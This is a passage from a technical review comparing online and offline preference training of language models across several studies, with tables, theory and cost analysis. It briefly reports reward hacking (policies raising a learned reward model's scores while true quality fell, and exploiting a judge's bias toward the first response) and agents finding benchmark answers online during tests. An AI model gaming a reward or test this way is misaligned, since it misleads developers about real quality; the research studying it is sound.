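Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the starting data, the loss and the distance equal, but did not control for compute. They used T5 models and four public preference datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. As in the GPO experiments, they relabelled every pair with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, here called "golden", and treated its preferences as the ground truth.

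The offline runs trained a policy with 770 million parameters on the relabelled pairs, using the IPO loss. The online runs first trained a second preference model of the same size on those pairs to imitate the golden model. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the second preference model chose the better one, and an IPO step updated the policy on that pair. The online runs therefore relied on an approximation of the golden model's labels, which the offline runs used directly.

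Tuning also favoured offline training. The online runs all used one configuration, with 4,000 steps of 32 pairs and a penalty strength of 0.1. For offline training, the team tried three learning rates, three penalty strengths and runs of up to 20,000 steps, and pooled all the checkpoints. The golden model judged each checkpoint on 2,048 prompts against a fixed opponent, a policy trained online with the golden model.

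Every method showed the usual pattern of win rate rising and then falling as KL divergence increased. At the same KL divergence, online policies generally had higher win rates than offline ones, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. Their advantage was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness.

### Five explanations for the gap

An online run sees a wider range of responses because the policy keeps changing, which might explain its lead over offline training. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since the same starting model takes the same steps on the same data. The match has to be exact, as losing one or two batches was enough to make the training curves diverge drastically. They then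 shuffled the pairs. The data was the same, but a response from step 3,900 could now appear in the first batch, when the policy would almost never write it.

On most datasets, training on the shuffled file did little better than training on the original recorded pairs, even after tuning. So the benefit of online training depended on when the policy was trained on each response. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled file brought offline training close to the online run. A little shuffling did no harm on any task, and quality dropped only when the order was heavily shuffled.

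To test whether the recorded responses were too poor to learn from, the team took the final policy of an online run, which had a very high win rate, sampled two responses from it for each prompt, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs for 20,000 steps produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the policy that generated the data.

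IPO's theory predicts a marked improvement on the reference, but not necessarily a policy as good as $\mu$, the source of the data, because IPO's optimum only shifts the reference towards responses that often beat $\mu$. With $\tau=0.1$, the probability of a response that beats $\mu$ 30% of the time, relative to one that beats it 10% of the time, rises by a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$. The runs showed hardly any improvement on the reference. Tang and colleagues also see a conflict with the theory here, but because they read it as predicting an improvement on $\mu$. Their conjecture about the cause seems right. The derivation assumes that $\mu$ can produce every response, whereas a heavily trained policy covers only a small part of the space.

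A follow-up compared two kinds of mixed pairs. Those combining a response from the starting model with one from the 800-step online policy worked much better than those combining responses from the 800-step and 4,000-step policies, although both kinds had a clear contrast in quality. The original pairs, whose responses the team had used to fine-tune the starting model, were also hard to beat. Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair resembled the policy's existing outputs.

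IPO trains the policy to tell better responses from worse ones. Offline policies were less accurate at this than a preference model of the same size, but that does not seem to explain their lower win rates. The small preference model agreed with the golden one on roughly 70% to 90% of its training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. (The preference model takes both responses as input together, which probably makes the task easier.) Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the recorded pairs correctly and online policies no more than about half, yet the online policies had the higher win rates. Among the offline checkpoints, accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated. No policy, online or offline, ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance.

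Offline training might do worse because the loss pushes one response up and the other down, so Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. Online training still did better, except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did as well or slightly better. With this loss, however, training on the shuffled file matched the online run, so the earlier finding about data order seems to hold mainly when training also pushes responses down. This may be because a good winner is worth imitating whenever it appears, while pushing down a response that the policy never generates achieves little.

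A final possibility is that the gap between offline and online training vanishes in larger models. Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters reached higher peak performance at about the same KL divergence. As policy size grew, training on the shuffled file closed much of the gap on two of the three tasks, but training on ordinary offline data closed it far more slowly. All runs used the same small preference model, and enlarging it too would probably widen online training's lead again.

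### A true judge and a learned one

Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a later comparison with larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and 70B on 100,000 responses from an NVIDIA model, and treated the scores of Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, as the ground truth for response quality. The fine-tuned model generated several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from real chatbot users. The researchers labelled the highest-scoring response as preferred and a random one as rejected. They chose this artificial setting over MT-Bench because MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much during training to distinguish the methods.

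The online runs generated four responses per prompt, which were scored by the true judge in some runs and by a reward model trained on the recorded pairs in others. The table gives win rates against the starting model on 1,024 held-out prompts, as decided by the true judge. The labels "RPO, KL" and "RPO, squared" refer to the two distances that RPO can use to match reward differences, and all RPO rows use four responses per prompt.

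| Loss | Responses | Scores in training | 8B (%) | 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | recorded | true judge | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | recorded | true judge | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| KTO | recorded | true judge | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| RPO, KL | recorded | true judge | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| RPO, squared | recorded | true judge | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| RPO, KL | fresh | true judge | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| RPO, squared (RLOO) | fresh | true judge | 77.9 | 78.5 |
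| RPO, KL | fresh | learned model | 57.3 | 52.9 |
| RPO, squared (RLOO) | fresh | learned model | 57.3 | 52.6 |

With the true judge, fresh responses beat recorded ones whenever the loss was the same. The gain with the KL distance was 8.4 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B. With the squared distance, it was 17.8 points at 8B but only 2.4 at 70B. Moving from two recorded responses per prompt to four made no consistent difference, so the number of responses doesn't explain the advantage of fresh ones.

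The choice of loss can still matter more than the choice of data. At 70B, online RLOO won 78.5% of comparisons and offline DPO won 81.7%. On a second set of 805 prompts, from AlpacaEval, RLOO won 76.1% and DPO won 82.2%. Several RLOO runs crashed partway, and RLOO's KL divergence grew faster than that of online RPO with the KL distance. The table may understate what online training can do at 70B, because each figure at that size comes from a single run and the online runs lasted at most 250 steps of 64 prompts, or 13% of the prompts, while the offline runs made a full pass.

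The online runs with the true judge also had an advantage over DPO because they received a new score for everything the policy wrote. The online runs with the learned reward model had the same information as DPO, and DPO did better than these runs, though not better than those with the true judge. At 8B, online training with the learned reward model reached 57.3%, compared with 70.5% for DPO. At 70B, it barely improved on the starting model, while DPO won more than four in five comparisons.

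The cause was reward hacking, or over-optimisation against a learned reward model. As training went on, the learned model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. The learned model had been trained only on responses from the starting model, and a policy optimised for high scores soon produces different ones. Even the 57.3% is optimistic, because Sun and colleagues used the true judge's scores on validation prompts to pick the best checkpoint. A developer with only the learned model would not have had those scores to show when to stop training.

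### Several rounds of training

Sun and colleagues then repeated the process. In each new offline round, the latest policy generates the responses, the true judge scores them, and training starts from that policy and uses it as the reference. The online runs also use the latest policy as the reference for each round. The table gives win rates against the original starting model.

| After round | 8B, offline DPO (%) | 70B, offline RPO (%) | 70B, online RPO (%) |
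|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0 | 75.9 | 85.7 |
| 2 | 76.1 | 85.2 | 88.3 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 90.3 | 90.1 |

By the third round, the 70B offline model had caught up with the online model on these prompts. On AlpacaEval, online training still scored slightly higher, at 93.8% to 92.2%. The 8B model did better after three offline rounds than after the best single online run.

These rounds are offline only in a limited sense, since the judge has to score a new dataset each time. The second round also used 100,000 new prompts, and the third combined 50,000 more with 50,000 old ones. Resetting the reference lets the policy move further from the original model than the penalty in a single run would allow. Without figures for the total distance, we can't tell how much of the gain came from this extra movement.

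The same judge scored the responses for training and for the final evaluation, which may make repeated rounds look better than they are. *REBEL* tested repeated rounds on outside benchmarks. Over three rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on its own best and worst responses, as ranked by the reward model ArmoRM. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 went from 48.3% to 50.0% and then 49.7%, and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, fell from 34.5 to 30.4 and then 30.0. *REBEL* tentatively attributes this to overfitting. Every round reused the same prompts, whereas NVIDIA kept adding new ones.

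### Where the two studies disagree

The two main studies reached opposite conclusions about whether online or offline training works better when a developer has only preference pairs. Tang and colleagues found that online training with a learned preference model beats offline training on the same pairs. Sun and colleagues found that online training with a learned reward model does far worse than offline training. The two experiments differ in many ways.

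| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | NVIDIA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | T5, 770 million to 11 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion |
| True judge | 11 billion parameters | 340 billion parameters |
| Learned judge | compares two responses | scores one response |
| Signal in the online loss | which response won | sizes of the scores |
| Recorded responses | from public datasets | from the starting model |
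| Loss | IPO on both sides | several, each tuned |
| Basis of comparison | equal KL divergence, and peaks | best checkpoint of each run |
| Test prompts | from the training data | held out |

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but some explain more than others. NVIDIA's recorded pairs came straight from the starting model, which the T5 experiments suggest is the best kind of offline data. That may be why DPO did so well, but it doesn't explain why the online runs did so badly. The losses worked with the true judge, so the problem must be the learned reward model. Its size relative to the judge probably isn't the cause, because the judge was 42 times as large as the 8B learned model and only 5 times as large as the 70B one, yet the 70B results were worse.

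How training uses the learned judge may matter more. Tang and colleagues found that an online policy easily exploited even a slight tendency in the preference model to favour whichever response came first, so they had the model judge each pair in both orders. They then trained the policy only on which response won. A loss that uses the sizes of the scores gives the policy more to exploit. The T5 study tested on prompts from the training data, so it can't show how well the benefits of a learned judge carry over to new prompts.

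The summarisation results in *REBEL* count against blaming single-response scores alone. Its reward models scored one summary at a time and were no larger than the policies. PPO, which uses the sizes of those scores, won 51.7% of GPT-4's comparisons at 1.4 billion parameters and 67.4% at 2.8 billion, against 42.7% and 53.7% for offline DPO. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the online runs took their prompts from a different dataset. Summarising Reddit posts is also a much narrower task than answering general chatbot questions, and may be easier for a reward model to learn. Even so, the learned score could be misleading. At 2.8 billion parameters it was slightly higher for offline DPO than for online DPO (2.40 to 2.37), although offline DPO's win rate in GPT-4's comparisons was nine points lower.

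Later work gives reasons to expect both outcomes. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that either RLHF or DPO can win, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent the right answer. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) attributes much of the advantage of repeated training to an explicit preference model.

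### Spending the same compute offline

None of these comparisons holds compute equal. Badrinath and colleagues use the summarisation results to support their case for spending the savings on a larger model. REBEL, the best online method there, takes a little over three times as much compute as DPO. Training Pythia 6.9B takes three to four times as much as training Pythia 1.4B. The two following runs should therefore cost about the same:

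| Run | Starting model's win rate (%) | Trained model's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL, 1.4 billion parameters | 24.9 | 55.1 |
| DPO, 6.9 billion parameters | 45.2 | 68.4 |

At this budget, the larger model trained offline scores 13 points higher than the small model trained online. But the larger model starts 20 points ahead, so its lead reflects its size more than the value of offline training. Online training added 30 points to the small model, and DPO added 23 to the large one.

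The argument also leaves out the compute needed to run the finished model. REBEL with 2.8 billion parameters reached 70.2%, about level with DPO at 6.9 billion. By the same estimate, it takes perhaps one and a half to two times as much compute to train, but it is less than half the size and so needs less compute each time someone uses it. For a product with many users, that saving soon outweighs the extra training compute. For a developer whose model size is fixed, the relevant comparison is at equal size, and at 6.9 billion parameters REBEL reached 78.1%, almost ten points above offline DPO.

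### Research agents trained offline

Offline training saves more when the model has to use the live web to generate a response. A research agent answers a hard question by searching, reading pages and searching again, so every response in an online run involves many paid searches. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 50 steps of GRPO on an agent with 8 billion parameters used about \$350 of searches, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate that two other teams' online runs cost more than \$2,900 and \$4,300 in searches alone.

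Their own agent, OffSeeker, starts from the open model Qwen3-8B and trains entirely offline. The team first fine-tunes it to imitate 33,000 research sessions from proprietary models, filtered for correct answers and sound format. The fine-tuned model then attempts each task several times, and a judge model scores the attempts. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gives up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total for DPO. As in NVIDIA's experiment, the preference pairs come from the same model that DPO then trains.

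The table compares OffSeeker with agents trained by online reinforcement learning. GAIA contains practical assistant tasks, BrowseComp has questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and BrowseComp-ZH is its Chinese counterpart. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Agent | Last stage of training | GAIA | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | imitation | 47.6 | 10.6 | 24.2 |
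| OffSeeker-8B | offline DPO | 51.5 | 12.8 | 26.6 |
| WebExplorer-8B | online | 47.6 | 14.6 | 31.8 |
| WebSailor-32B | online | 53.2 | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| DeepDive-9B | imitation | – | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| DeepDive-9B | online | – | 6.3 | 15.1 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | imitation | 66.0 | 24.4 | 28.3 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | online | 74.1 | 35.3 | 44.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | online | 70.9 | 43.4 | 46.7 |

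OffSeeker matches WebSailor-32B, a model four times its size, and beats WebExplorer-8B on GAIA. It loses to WebExplorer-8B on both BrowseComp tests, and the best online agents score far higher. Zhou and colleagues are therefore right that a good small agent doesn't need online training, but the table gives no reason to think offline training can match the best online results.

The comparison is also not controlled, because the agents differ in base model, training tasks and tools. Comparing each agent before and after its last training stage is more informative, but the results are mixed. On BrowseComp-ZH, online training raised WebSailor-v2's score by 15.8 points and lowered DeepDive's by 0.6, while DPO raised OffSeeker's by 2.4. Most of OffSeeker's performance came from imitation, and a version trained on only 2,000 sessions already scored 19.7 on the same benchmark.

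Zhou and colleagues put OffSeeker's search costs during training at zero, which leaves out the cost of making the data. Their tasks take an average of 11.2 tool calls, so 33,000 sessions contain roughly 370,000 calls. If all of them were searches, they would cost about \$370 at the paper's price of \$1 per thousand, about as much as the 50 GRPO steps, not counting any fees for the proprietary models. Anyone who later trains on the released data avoids these costs.

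Better data have since made offline agents much better. *OpenSeeker* (2026) describes an agent with 30 billion parameters that learned only by imitating 11,700 sessions and beat Tongyi DeepResearch on BrowseComp-ZH. Its successor, described in *OpenSeeker-v2* (2026), trained on 10,600 harder sessions and beat Tongyi DeepResearch on both BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, scoring 46.0 and 58.1. Neither agent used preference pairs or reinforcement learning.

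*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter agent, close to OffSeeker's size, that had reached 61.6 on BrowseComp by October 2026. OffSeeker had scored 12.8 in January. Pang, Su and colleagues blocked websites that host the benchmark's answers, which other agents had been finding during tests. Their agent scored 55.5 after imitation alone. Plain online reinforcement learning then lowered the score, while a version adapted to agents that summarise their own history when it grows too long raised it from 55.5 to 61.6.

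## Why online training does better: fresh samples or a separate reward model

Online training often does better than offline training even when its reward model was trained on the same preference pairs as the offline policy. This is surprising because the reward model is only a summary of those pairs. By the data processing inequality from information theory, it can lose information about what people prefer but cannot add any. The new responses sampled during online training add none either, because no person judges them.

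In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policies if the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward, the policy can represent the solution, and training solves every step perfectly. This holds regardless of how few preference pairs there are or what they cover.

They also ran an experiment close to these conditions, in which Pythia models learned to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, with one extra layer to produce a score. For the online runs, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on that pair with the same settings as the offline run. The online runs won by 10 to 12 points in GPT-4o's comparisons, whether the dataset was complete or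 much reduced. A further round of training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without new human judgements.

This procedure is only loosely online, because the policy generated all the responses for each round before the round began. The gain therefore did not depend on updating the generator at every step. The gain is also consistent with the inequality, which limits only the information in the pairs, because a training method can waste some of that information. The competing explanations differ on what offline training wastes or fails to control.

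### Coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* locates the problem in responses that the data lack. It assumes that the reference policy wrote the recorded responses, and measures coverage by the largest ratio between the probability a policy gives a response and the probability the reference gives it. If the ratio is 100, an error on that response matters 100 times as much in use as it did in the training data. There are two conditions:

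$$\text{Global: }\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\ \text{ for every policy }\pi$$

$$\text{Local: }\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_\varepsilon\ \text{ for every }\pi\text{ with }\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\le\varepsilon$$

DPO and IPO need the global condition, while the local one is enough for online RLHF. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $e$ on the reference policy's responses, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most order $C\sqrt{e}$, and RLHF by at most order $C_\varepsilon\sqrt{e}$. Here $\varepsilon=2R/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest absolute score the reward model can give.

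Suppose the reference gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and never gives $y_3$. A policy that always answers $y_3$ has an infinite ratio, so the global condition fails. The local condition holds because any policy with a finite KL divergence never answers $y_3$, and its ratios cannot exceed 2. Under DPO, even a small error can then make the KL divergence infinite. For example, with $\beta=1$, implicit rewards that are 0.01 too low on both recorded responses leave 1% of the probability for $y_3$. Online RLHF prevents this because its penalty covers the responses the policy gives.

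A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so both constants are finite, but the global one is too large to be useful. There are about $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so at least one has a reference probability of $10^{-510}$ or less. A policy that always gives that response has a ratio of at least $10^{510}$.

Online RLHF is better protected because the reward model's scores are limited. In the formula for $\pi^*$, scores between $-R$ and $R$ can multiply a reference probability by at most $e^{2R/\beta}$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=1$, a response with a reference probability of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.74%. With $\beta=0.1$, the maximum factor is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, which is too large to give any protection.

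The same paper tests this explanation with a method called HyPO, which trains on recorded pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh responses from the current policy. HyPO uses no labels for those responses and no reward model, so any gain must come from controlling drift. On Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% with 1.4 billion parameters and from 44.4% to 50.5% with 2.8 billion. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger. Both win rates are still below PPO's in the *REBEL* experiments, which used mostly the same set-up, so controlling drift must account for only part of PPO's advantage.

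Responses missing from the data are less of a problem when the model can generalise from those it has seen. In a simulation, each of 100 possible responses had 16 numerical features, the reward was a weighted sum of the features, and the data compared only the first 50 responses. Both DPO and online training raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not in the data. In another simulation, where responses shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality. The data must therefore cover the features that determine quality, which are far fewer than the possible responses.

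Swamy and colleagues object that a gap remained even though their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because DPO's penalty acts on whatever responses it trains on. The online runs used responses from the policy being trained, while the offline runs used a dataset of summaries from many policies.

### Rewards that are simpler than policies

Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, which starts from the observation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A footnote in their paper gives the example of a maze. A model can learn what counts as success from people's preference for routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to learn a policy directly, it has to learn the right direction at every point in the maze.

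The same asymmetry appears in the formula for text. A reward model scores a finished response, but the optimal policy has to choose each token before the rest exists:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid x,y_{\le t}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid x,y_{<t}\big]}$$

Each expectation averages over every way the reference might finish the response. A policy that fits the preferences directly has to learn these averages at every token, even if the underlying reward is simple.

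This alone does not resolve the puzzle, because in the theorem both methods can use the same set of functions. Swamy and colleagues add that large networks tend to find simple functions first and need fewer examples to learn them. Fitting a reward model therefore selects a simple reward, and the online stage searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline training searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that an offline method restricted to that smaller set would reach the same solution, but they know of no convenient way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model first.

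Several of their tests count against other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if extra samples made optimisation easier. Summaries also seem easy to judge. When a reward model chose the best of several summaries written by the policy, one much smaller than the policy chose about as well as one of the same size, and a larger one did no better.

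The researchers also built a new dataset in which the starting policy wrote every response and GPT-4o chose the winners. With this dataset, however, offline DPO did as well as one round of online DPO from the starting policy. Part of the original gap must therefore have come from where the responses came from, which agrees with the T5 and NVIDIA experiments. A round of online DPO after offline DPO still helped, so the reward model still added something.

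If the verification argument is right, the gap should also disappear when generating a summary is about as easy as judging one. In one test, summaries were only two words long, which left almost nothing to plan, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about 1 point. In a second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. Computing this score requires the human summary, and a model that had that summary could copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement in this test, although there was room to improve, since a second epoch of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

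Both results are consistent with the argument, but also with competing explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the data cover them much better. A reward model without access to the human summary probably predicts ROUGE-L badly, in which case its labels would help little under any of the explanations.

### Why a policy is a poor judge

Any policy can serve as a judge through its implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta$. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared this with a separate reward model, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B as base models. The separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of runs on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in over 90% of runs on pairs from other datasets. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at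 worst.

An online run depends on this kind of generalisation, since the policy soon writes responses unlike those in the recorded pairs. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that an implicit reward can learn to recognise good responses without learning to generate them. This counts against the suggestion that it generalises differently from a separate reward model built from the same network because it must learn to do both. An implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ while the probability of a correct response rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so a model that solved a problem once in a billion attempts would still solve it at most about once in 45,000.

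They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, Pythia-1B's implicit reward ranked the correct route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but Pythia-1B generated no correct routes.

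The Hamiltonian result counts against part of the verification argument. Swamy and colleagues attribute the implicit reward's lower accuracy in their own tests to the greater complexity of what a policy has to learn. In the Hamiltonian task, however, the implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the separate reward model, even though checking an answer is far easier than generating one. One synthetic task doesn't settle how much data a policy needs in ordinary language, but it suggests looking for another cause of the lower accuracy.

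Razin and colleagues find a difference in how separate and implicit reward models compute their scores. A separate reward model applies a linear function to the network's internal representation of the whole response. If training raises the score of "Yes, you can freeze it", the score of "Freezing works fine" will usually rise too, since the two have similar representations. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, $\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$. Raising it for the first sentence makes those words more likely, but may leave the paraphrase's score unchanged or lower it.

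They then trained implicit rewards and separate reward models on UltraFeedback, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit reward did worse than the reward model on responses that another model had paraphrased or translated, but as well or better on questions about mathematics or code. Lin and colleagues had found that the reward model did better when the test changed from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, so its advantage on new prompts seems to depend on the subject. Its advantage on new wording, which an online policy keeps producing, is better established.

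### Separating the samples from the labels

To measure how much fresh responses and a separate reward model each contribute, an experiment has to change one without the other. Zhang did this with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's HH data. A reward model built on Mistral 7B supplied the true preferences. The smaller, learned reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and was trained only on the recorded pairs. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each using a third of the prompts. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and the learned reward model selected the best and worst of them.

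Lin and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Gemma 2B, and the table shows both sets of results. Zhang's figures, for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, average the win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses. Lin's are win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Responses | Source of labels | Zhang (%) | Lin and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| recorded | dataset (DPO) | 63.3 | 10.1 |
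| recorded | dataset and reward model's probabilities (DP3O) | 68.0 | – |
| fresh | policy's implicit reward | 66.8 | 11.1 |
| fresh | reward model's choice of winner | 72.7 | 13.9 |
| fresh | reward model's probabilities | 74.3 | – |

In Zhang's experiment, fresh responses improve results by 3.5 points even when the policy's own implicit reward labels them. Labeling them with a separate reward model instead adds another 5.9 points, which is nearly two-thirds of iterative DPO's advantage, and the share is slightly larger in the Gemma results. Adding the reward model first, while keeping the recorded responses, closes half the gap to iterative DPO. Fresh responses and the reward model contribute similar amounts, and the best results need both.

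The shares could change in other settings. The dataset has only a few thousand prompts, which favours whichever judge learns from fewer examples. Zhang doesn't report KL divergences, so the iterative policy may also have gained by moving further from the reference. Its average win rate was only 41.2% after the first round, and it was still slightly behind offline DPO after the second.

### DP3O: the reward model without the sampling

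The second row of the table is the method that Zhang proposes, distilled preference probability policy optimisation (DP3O). The developer trains a reward model on the recorded pairs and uses it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that $y_w$ really is the better response in each pair. The policy then trains on a mixture of this estimate and the recorded label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[q\log\sigma(z)+(1-q)\log\sigma(-z)\big],\qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

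As before, $z$ is the margin between the two implicit rewards. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(z)=q$. If $\hat p=0.7$, the target margin is 0.85 with $\alpha=0$ and 1.73 with $\alpha=0.5$. With $\alpha=1$, the loss reduces to DPO's. If the reward model assigns the recorded preference a probability of only $\hat p=0.2$, the target is −1.39 at $\alpha=0$, so the policy learns the reverse of that preference. At $\alpha=0.5$, the target is 0.41, a weak preference in the recorded direction.

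At $\alpha=0$, DP3O is RPO's loss with the KL distance, except that the scores come from a model trained on the same pairs. It is also close to reward distillation, which reached 64.6% in this experiment. Smoothing every label by the same amount gave 54.7%, worse than plain DPO, so the benefit comes from identifying which labels are doubtful. Every value of $\alpha$ below 1 that Zhang tried beat DPO.

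DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, 42% less than the 2.67 hours for iterative DPO. Plain DPO took 0.92 hours. Zhang describes the results of DP3O and iterative DPO as comparable, but they differ by 4.7 points in the table. The gap is wider against the dataset's preferred responses, at 7.9 points (53.2% to 61.1%).

The gains over DPO were smaller on larger models. DP3O raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B. Reward distillation had already reached 16.6% on Mistral, and the sampling error on each figure is about 1.3 points. MT-Bench scores did not change. The average over six knowledge and reasoning tests rose by 1.1 points for Mistral and 1.8 for Llama. Both models were still worse at school mathematics than before preference training, although the drop was smaller with DP3O than with DPO.

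Zhang's theory explains how a reward model can help without adding information. Suppose labellers choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ 70% of the time. A single recorded label is then 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.21, while the true probability is always 0.7, so training on true probabilities gives a less noisy loss. A reward model's estimate of the probability keeps some of this benefit because it combines evidence from many similar pairs. But it also adds an error proportional to $1-\alpha$ and to the reward model's inaccuracy, so DP3O beats DPO only if the reward model is accurate enough.

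A second theorem concerns how accurate that model will be. If a learner picks the best-fitting function from a set of $|\mathcal F|$ candidates that includes the truth, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its average squared Hellinger distance from the true preference probabilities (a measure of how far two distributions differ) is at most

$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}$$

after $n$ comparisons. A larger set gives a weaker guarantee, and Zhang argues that implicit rewards form the larger set. In Pythia-1.4B, the final layer that scores responses has about 2,000 parameters, while the one that predicts tokens has 103 million. When Zhang replaced the training labels with coin flips, DPO memorised nearly all of them over three epochs, while the reward model stayed at chance.

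The coin-flip test is better evidence than the parameter count. Both models can adjust more than a billion parameters beneath the final layer, so the reward model could probably memorise random labels too, given enough training. Upper bounds also cannot prove that one learner is worse than another. The test shows that, with these training settings, DPO fits noise that the reward model does not, which is close to what Swamy and colleagues mean by a preference for simple functions.

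### Learning only which response is best

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) analyses greedy methods, which optimise the current reward estimate with a KL penalty and do not deliberately explore. Earlier theoretical work evaluated such methods by how closely they recover the whole optimal policy. Kang judges the learned reward only by whether its top-ranked response is truly the best, and calls the loss from choosing a worse response temperature-zero regret.

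The second standard is much easier to meet. If the true rewards of two responses are 1 and 0 and the estimates are 0.8 and 0.1, the learner picks the right response. But with $\beta=1$ and equal reference probabilities, its policy gives that response a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.73.

| Measure | Recovering the whole policy | Finding the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Offline error after $n$ comparisons | order $1/n$ | order $e^{-cn}$ for some constant $c$ |
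| Total online loss over $T$ rounds | order $\log T$ | bounded |

The faster rates depend on a minimum gap between the best response and all others. Once the estimation error is small enough relative to that gap, the method picks the best response and the loss drops to zero. In a simulation with six possible responses, online regret was close to zero well before round 100, and an exponential curve fitted the decline in offline regret better than $1/n$ did.

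These results help explain why a reward model fitted to modest data can choose well among sampled responses, but not why online training beats offline training. Kang assumes exact fitting and a reward class that contains the true reward. Under those conditions DPO and RLHF are equivalent, as in Swamy and colleagues' theorem. Both offline and online learning reach the best response quickly, and the constant in the guarantee is worse for online learning. The assumption of a minimum gap is also hard to apply to language, because the best answer usually has a paraphrase that is just as good. Even with a reward model that scores the best response highest, that response still has to be found among $10^{510}$ possibilities.

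### When the learned reward model fails

The explanations all start from the fact that the recorded pairs do not determine how a policy behaves on other responses, but they imply different remedies. HyPO added a penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses and closed only part of the gap with online training, which suggests that coverage is not the whole problem. Using a reward model on recorded responses doesn't seem to be enough either, since DP3O did this and closed only about half the gap. The DP3O result fits the verification argument, because DP3O ties the policy to a simple reward only on the recorded pairs and leaves it free elsewhere.

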